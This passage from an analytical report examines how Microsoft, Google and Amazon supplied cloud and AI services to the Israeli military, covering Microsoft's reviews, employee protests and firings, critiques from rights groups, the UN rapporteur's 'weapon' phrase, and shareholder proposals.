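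Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Smith (2025), told employees on 25 September that Microsoft had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* identifies the unit as Unit 8200. Microsoft's final report in June 2026, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, left the factual findings unchanged.

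To protect customer privacy, investigators in this second review used only Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails, and did not open the ministry's files. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information the company could not access. The review supports Dembinsky's claim that the army used commercial storage and AI. Without the files, it cannot show what was in the recordings or whether any of them led to a strike. For the same reason, the earlier finding of "no evidence" of harm is little help in judging whether harm occurred.

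In May 2026 Globes reported that the head of Microsoft Israel was leaving after an investigation into whether local managers had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used the company's systems. This is another reason to be cautious about the first review, because if the managers had not been open, interviewing employees was a poor way to learn how the ministry used those systems.

### What the army did next

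The army kept turning to civilian technology, as Karadi had urged in July 2024, but moved much of its business away from Microsoft. Microsoft's withdrawal seems to have changed the army's supplier more than its practice. Globes reported estimates that by May 2026 defence computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. The ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted a smaller one. The Guardian's sources had said that Unit 8200 planned to move its surveillance data to AWS.

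Mamram's plan for an AI factory, which Colonel Yavin announced in December 2025, goes further. With tens of thousands of graphics processors, Mamram could do far more AI work under its own control, and a company could not switch off processors that the army owned. That may have been part of the appeal, since Microsoft had disabled services less than three months earlier. But the plan also relies on neoclouds, so the army would still depend on outside suppliers. The project's size suggests that the army expects a great deal from AI, but it is weaker evidence of what AI had already done for the army by July 2024. It is unclear how much of the factory Mamram has built.

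## How did the companies, their workers and critics respond?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft do not appear to have responded publicly to Dembinsky's talk. Responsible Statecraft's article includes no reply from any of them, and the company statements that journalists later quoted alongside her remarks were general. Workers and rights groups said much more, beginning with a complaint about a logo.

### The sponsor logo

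Google Cloud had sponsored the IT for IDF conference before the war. According to Poulson's *Microsoft and Google have been working closely with the Israeli military*, it was a platinum sponsor in 2022, which earned one of its managers a place on the programme. The conference site listed it as a sponsor again in 2023, when Laura Bouaziz, a Google Cloud engineer, gave a talk on generative AI.

Google Cloud's logo was on the sponsor list until the afternoon of Monday 8 July 2024, two days before the event. By Tuesday afternoon, its logo and Cisco's were gone. Natali Gabay, who ran marketing and events at People and Computers, told 404 Media that she hadn't known Google Cloud was on the list and that it was not a sponsor as far as she knew. "It's possible that we used their logo by mistake," she said. Cisco denied being a sponsor. Google did not respond to several requests for comment.

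The Intercept's *Google Was Set to Host an Israeli Military Conference* later reported that internal Google documents named the company as a co-sponsor, which a mistake on the organiser's website can't explain. Judging by the website alone, a mistake is plausible, because an organiser who reuses last year's page can easily leave an old sponsor on it, and two logos disappearing together looks like somebody correcting a list.

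Perhaps Google agreed to sponsor the conference and withdrew at the last moment, in which case Gabay's account and the documents could both be accurate. The campaign No Tech for Apartheid, which first noticed the logo, believed complaints from Google workers had helped get it removed. Nobody has published evidence of who asked for the removal or whether Google paid anything.

Later in 2024, a web listing named Google as host and co-sponsor of an Israeli defence technology conference in Tel Aviv. The page disappeared after The Intercept contacted the company. A spokesperson said Google was "not associated with this event" but did not explain the listing.

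### What the companies said about military use

For years before Dembinsky spoke, Google had answered questions about Nimbus by saying that ministries such as finance, healthcare, transport and education used it. The company had also said that the work was "not directed at" secret or very sensitive military computing that weapons or intelligence agencies depend on.

On a strict reading, Dembinsky did not contradict Google's statement. The statement is about Nimbus, and she is not on record naming that contract. It rules out only some military work, and she did not say what Google's cloud did for the army. The phrase "directed at" also describes a project's purpose, but customers can use a product for other things. Poulson, writing in the spring before the talk, thought the statement was roughly consistent with what was then known, because Google seemed to work with Lotem and the regional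 commands rather than with more sensitive organisations such as Unit 8200.

But if the narrow reading is right, the statement is not very reassuring. Someone who had heard about finance and healthcare would not expect the head of the army's computing unit to name Google among her wartime suppliers. The reporters' own sources are a bigger problem for Google than Dembinsky is, because they said that the army made most of its wartime purchases from Google and Amazon through Nimbus, and that large cloud companies were serving units that handle classified information. Even so, the article doesn't establish that Google in particular handled classified work.

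Some critics have described Google's claim as broader than it was, which makes it easier to refute. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks allegations against companies, describes it as a claim to work only with civilian agencies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, ends its quotation at "military workloads", leaving out the qualification about weapons and intelligence. EFF makes a better argument in the same article, citing reports that the contract may let the Israeli government use anything in Google's cloud catalogue for any purpose. If so, Google's intended uses for the project would do little to limit what the army may do with it.

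Amazon said even less. In its coverage of the August investigation, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics quoted an Amazon statement about making its technology available to "all our customers, wherever they are located". The rest of the statement was about employee safety and humanitarian relief, and none of it mentioned the army or the talk. Microsoft gave its first substantial public account in May 2025, in response to reports based on leaked records.

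### Workers and the dismissals at Google

Hundreds of Google and Amazon workers had signed an open letter against Nimbus in 2021, and No Tech for Apartheid grew out of this opposition. In March 2024 a Google Cloud engineer, Eddie Hatfield, interrupted the head of Google Israel at an industry conference in New York. Google fired him days later. In April employees held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine people, and Google fired many more.

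Google fired 28 workers in the first round, the number given by 404 Media and Data Center Dynamics. Further firings over the next days brought the total to about 50, the number given by Responsible Statecraft and The Intercept. Poulson, writing at the time, counted roughly 50 in two weeks. Dozens of the workers took a complaint to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law. All of this happened before Dembinsky's talk, so neither number reflects how Google treated people who objected to the talk.

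Gabriel Schubiner, a former Google employee who organises with No Tech for Apartheid, responded in the August article. Google's AI principles at the time ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Schubiner said such principles had "no real effect" and served as public relations, because the companies could not know in real time how customers were using their services. Microsoft later made a similar admission about software on customers' own servers. This lack of knowledge is a good reason to doubt a company's assurances, but it also makes it harder to show that a company knew about any particular misuse.

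### Rights groups

Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told +972 and Local Call that neither Google nor Amazon had disclosed what human rights checks, if any, it had made before joining Nimbus, or which uses it would forbid. Nadim Nashif, director of the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, wanted the companies to make sure that nobody used their products to harm people. He thought the difference between civilian and military sales mattered more under an occupation, and that Israeli companies and the army were too close for anyone to set limits.

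In late 2024, EFF cited Dembinsky's confirmation and her slides, alongside the finding about surveillance data on Amazon's servers, and called on Google and Amazon to tell the public how the army was using their technology. EFF holds that the misuse of general-purpose technology, which includes rented storage, should not by itself make the supplier liable. It thinks a company does wrong if it intentionally provides a specific service that facilitates abuses, or if it deliberately avoids finding out how customers use its products. As an example of such a service, EFF gave a module that Cisco is accused of building for China's internet surveillance system to identify members of the Falun Gong religious movement.

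The talk is poor evidence of that kind of wrongdoing, since Dembinsky named suppliers but no particular services. It better supports the argument EFF made in 2026, after Amazon had ignored its letters and Google had repeatedly promised answers. EFF conceded that conclusive public evidence of misuse had not emerged for all the companies, but argued that they should still act on credible risk by publishing an independent human rights assessment of Nimbus and committing to suspend services where serious harm was likely enough. Dembinsky's statement that commercial clouds had made a large difference in the fighting is a good reason to carry out such an assessment, though it doesn't show what the assessment would find.

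Other critics were less careful with her words. Dembinsky was addressing a conference, and the journalist Yuval Abraham obtained a recording, but Truthout's *US Tech Giants Are Storing Data for Israeli Military*, published within days of the August article, said she had told Abraham about the benefits of AI. It also attributed the "operational effectiveness" to AI alone, six months before the Associated Press did.

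### Ordinary business, or a dangerous dependence?

Israelis who worked on the army's move to the cloud saw little unusual in it. Kushnir, whose firm helps units to migrate, said the same companies run similar clouds for governments and militaries in the United States, Britain and NATO, and he did not fear that the protests would succeed. Amazon had indeed signed an agreement in 2021 to store classified material for Britain's intelligence agencies, and in 2024 Australia announced a $1.3 billion cloud for top-secret intelligence on Amazon's servers. Navot, his colleague, argued that digital technology changes in months, so the army could keep up only by buying from civilian companies.

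This shows that selling cloud services to armies is ordinary business, but it doesn't answer Campbell and EFF, who were asking whether the companies check what a particular customer does. Kushnir's forecast was only partly right, since Microsoft did withdraw some services in 2025, although the army could turn to Microsoft's competitors.

The Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation, and its affiliated investment adviser JLens defended the Nimbus contract. In The Jewish Press (2025), they objected to critics who portray Nimbus as solely military, and said these critics were disregarding Israel's lawful need for modern defence technology after the attacks of 7 October. They were right that Nimbus serves the whole government. However, they also wrote that Alphabet, Google's parent company, plays a vital role in "safeguarding Israeli civilians", which defends the contract's security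 uses more openly than Google has.

Some people on the Israeli side worried that the army was giving up too much control. Dadon, the former head of defence purchasing, compared uploading the army's material to "handing over the keys of a Mercedes to someone else". He thought the army needed the cloud anyway and said he did not know how to solve the problem. He also thought it would be almost impossible to return to the army's own servers, because by then it would have far more data than they could hold and would have to start deleting it. An intelligence source remembered asking about the security risk and being told that the value of the cloud far outweighed it.

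The worry became more concrete after Microsoft withdrew its services. In *Microsoft's kill switch threatens Israel's national security*, Shwartz Altshuler, a fellow at the Israel Democracy Institute, a research body, argued that keeping servers on Israeli soil is not enough if an American company can still switch them off. She extended the warning to Nimbus, but the leaked terms of that contract reportedly forbid Amazon and Google from cutting Israel off. If those reports are accurate, her warning applies much more to Microsoft than to Amazon and Google.

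### The "weapon" phrase at the United Nations

The talk reached its most prominent audience in June 2025, through a report by Francesca Albanese, the UN Special Rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories. The findings are her own, as special rapporteurs are independent experts appointed by the Human Rights Council. In the advance version (A/HRC/59/23; United Nations, 2025), she writes that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon give almost the whole Israeli government access to their cloud and AI technologies, and that they stepped in when the army's internal cloud overloaded in October 2023. She ends the passage with the "weapon" phrase, which she attributes to an unnamed Israeli colonel speaking about "cloud tech" and "citing these companies".

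Dembinsky named the companies in the same talk, so "citing these companies" is literally true. But the phrase's placement suggests that she was calling their products a weapon, when she was most likely describing the army's own cloud. Albanese lost the original meaning by writing of cloud technology in general, right after a passage about the suppliers.

Her footnote for the phrase is a link to a YouTube video, which she also cites for the overload. She gives time references for some other videos but not this one, and she does not quote the sentence containing the phrase. If the video includes that sentence, a Hebrew speaker could probably settle what Dembinsky meant.

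The difference matters because Albanese urges the International Criminal Court and national courts to investigate corporate executives. If a customer publicly called a company's product a weapon, prosecutors could use this to argue that the company knew what it was selling, but an officer's description of the army's own servers would be much less useful to them. The rest of Albanese's account of the overload doesn't depend on the phrase and broadly matches what Dembinsky said, except that she gave no date for the first purchases from the companies.

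Computer Weekly's *Tech firms complicit in 'economy of genocide', says UN rapporteur* repeated Albanese's version and displayed the phrase prominently. Computer Weekly asked every company in the article for comment, and only the arms maker Lockheed Martin replied.

### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders were pressing Google and Amazon over Nimbus before the talk, The Intercept reported in *Google and Amazon Face Shareholder Revolt Over Israeli Defense Work* (2022). The most successful proposal came at Microsoft, where about 60 investors, led by an order of Catholic sisters, asked the company on 1 July 2025 to report on how well it prevents customers from using its AI and cloud products to violate human rights.

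Three weeks later, the campaign for this proposal used the "weapon" phrase in a press release from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation. *Unprecedented investor action demands Microsoft answer for reported involvement in Gaza genocide* (2025) took the phrase from the UN report and applied it to Microsoft's Azure, although the original remark was most likely about the army's own servers. It then quoted a campaigner who said that Microsoft was "now acting as a weapons company".

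The investors had much better evidence than Dembinsky's talk and could make their argument without it. Their briefing, *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, draws heavily on Microsoft's own record. In 2023 a law firm that Microsoft had hired recommended that it consider assessing its military contracts, and the investors found no public confirmation that it had done so. They also argued that Microsoft's first review in 2025 had missed problems that journalists found in internal company documents.

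The proposal won 26.34% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. Institutional Shareholder Services, one of the two main firms that advise shareholders on how to vote, supported it, which GeekWire called rare for a first-time filing. The other firm, Glass Lewis, opposed it, as did JLens, which linked the proposal to the movement to boycott Israel.

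PRI's *Report on Human Rights Risks in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Areas* records that a comparable proposal at Alphabet in 2025 got only 4.50% of the vote. But Alphabet's founders control about half of the votes through special shares, so support among the other shareholders was probably nearer 9%. Another Alphabet proposal in 2026 cited Nimbus as an example of a contract that might not fit the company's data policies. Fortune (2026) reported that the world's largest sovereign wealth fund backed that proposal.

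The American Baptist Home Mission Societies asked Amazon's board to report on cases where the company's AI and cloud sales conflicted with its policies on responsible AI. The proposal's text, from the Catholic social justice centre IPJC (2026), cites the 2024 investigation for the claims that Israel stored surveillance data on AWS and sometimes used it to help with airstrikes. Those claims come from the reporters' intelligence sources, not from Dembinsky's talk. The Jerusalem Post reported that Amazon declined to comment on the proposal. By February 2026 the company was planning to keep it from a vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Block Investor Vote on AI Services for Israel, DHS* (2026).
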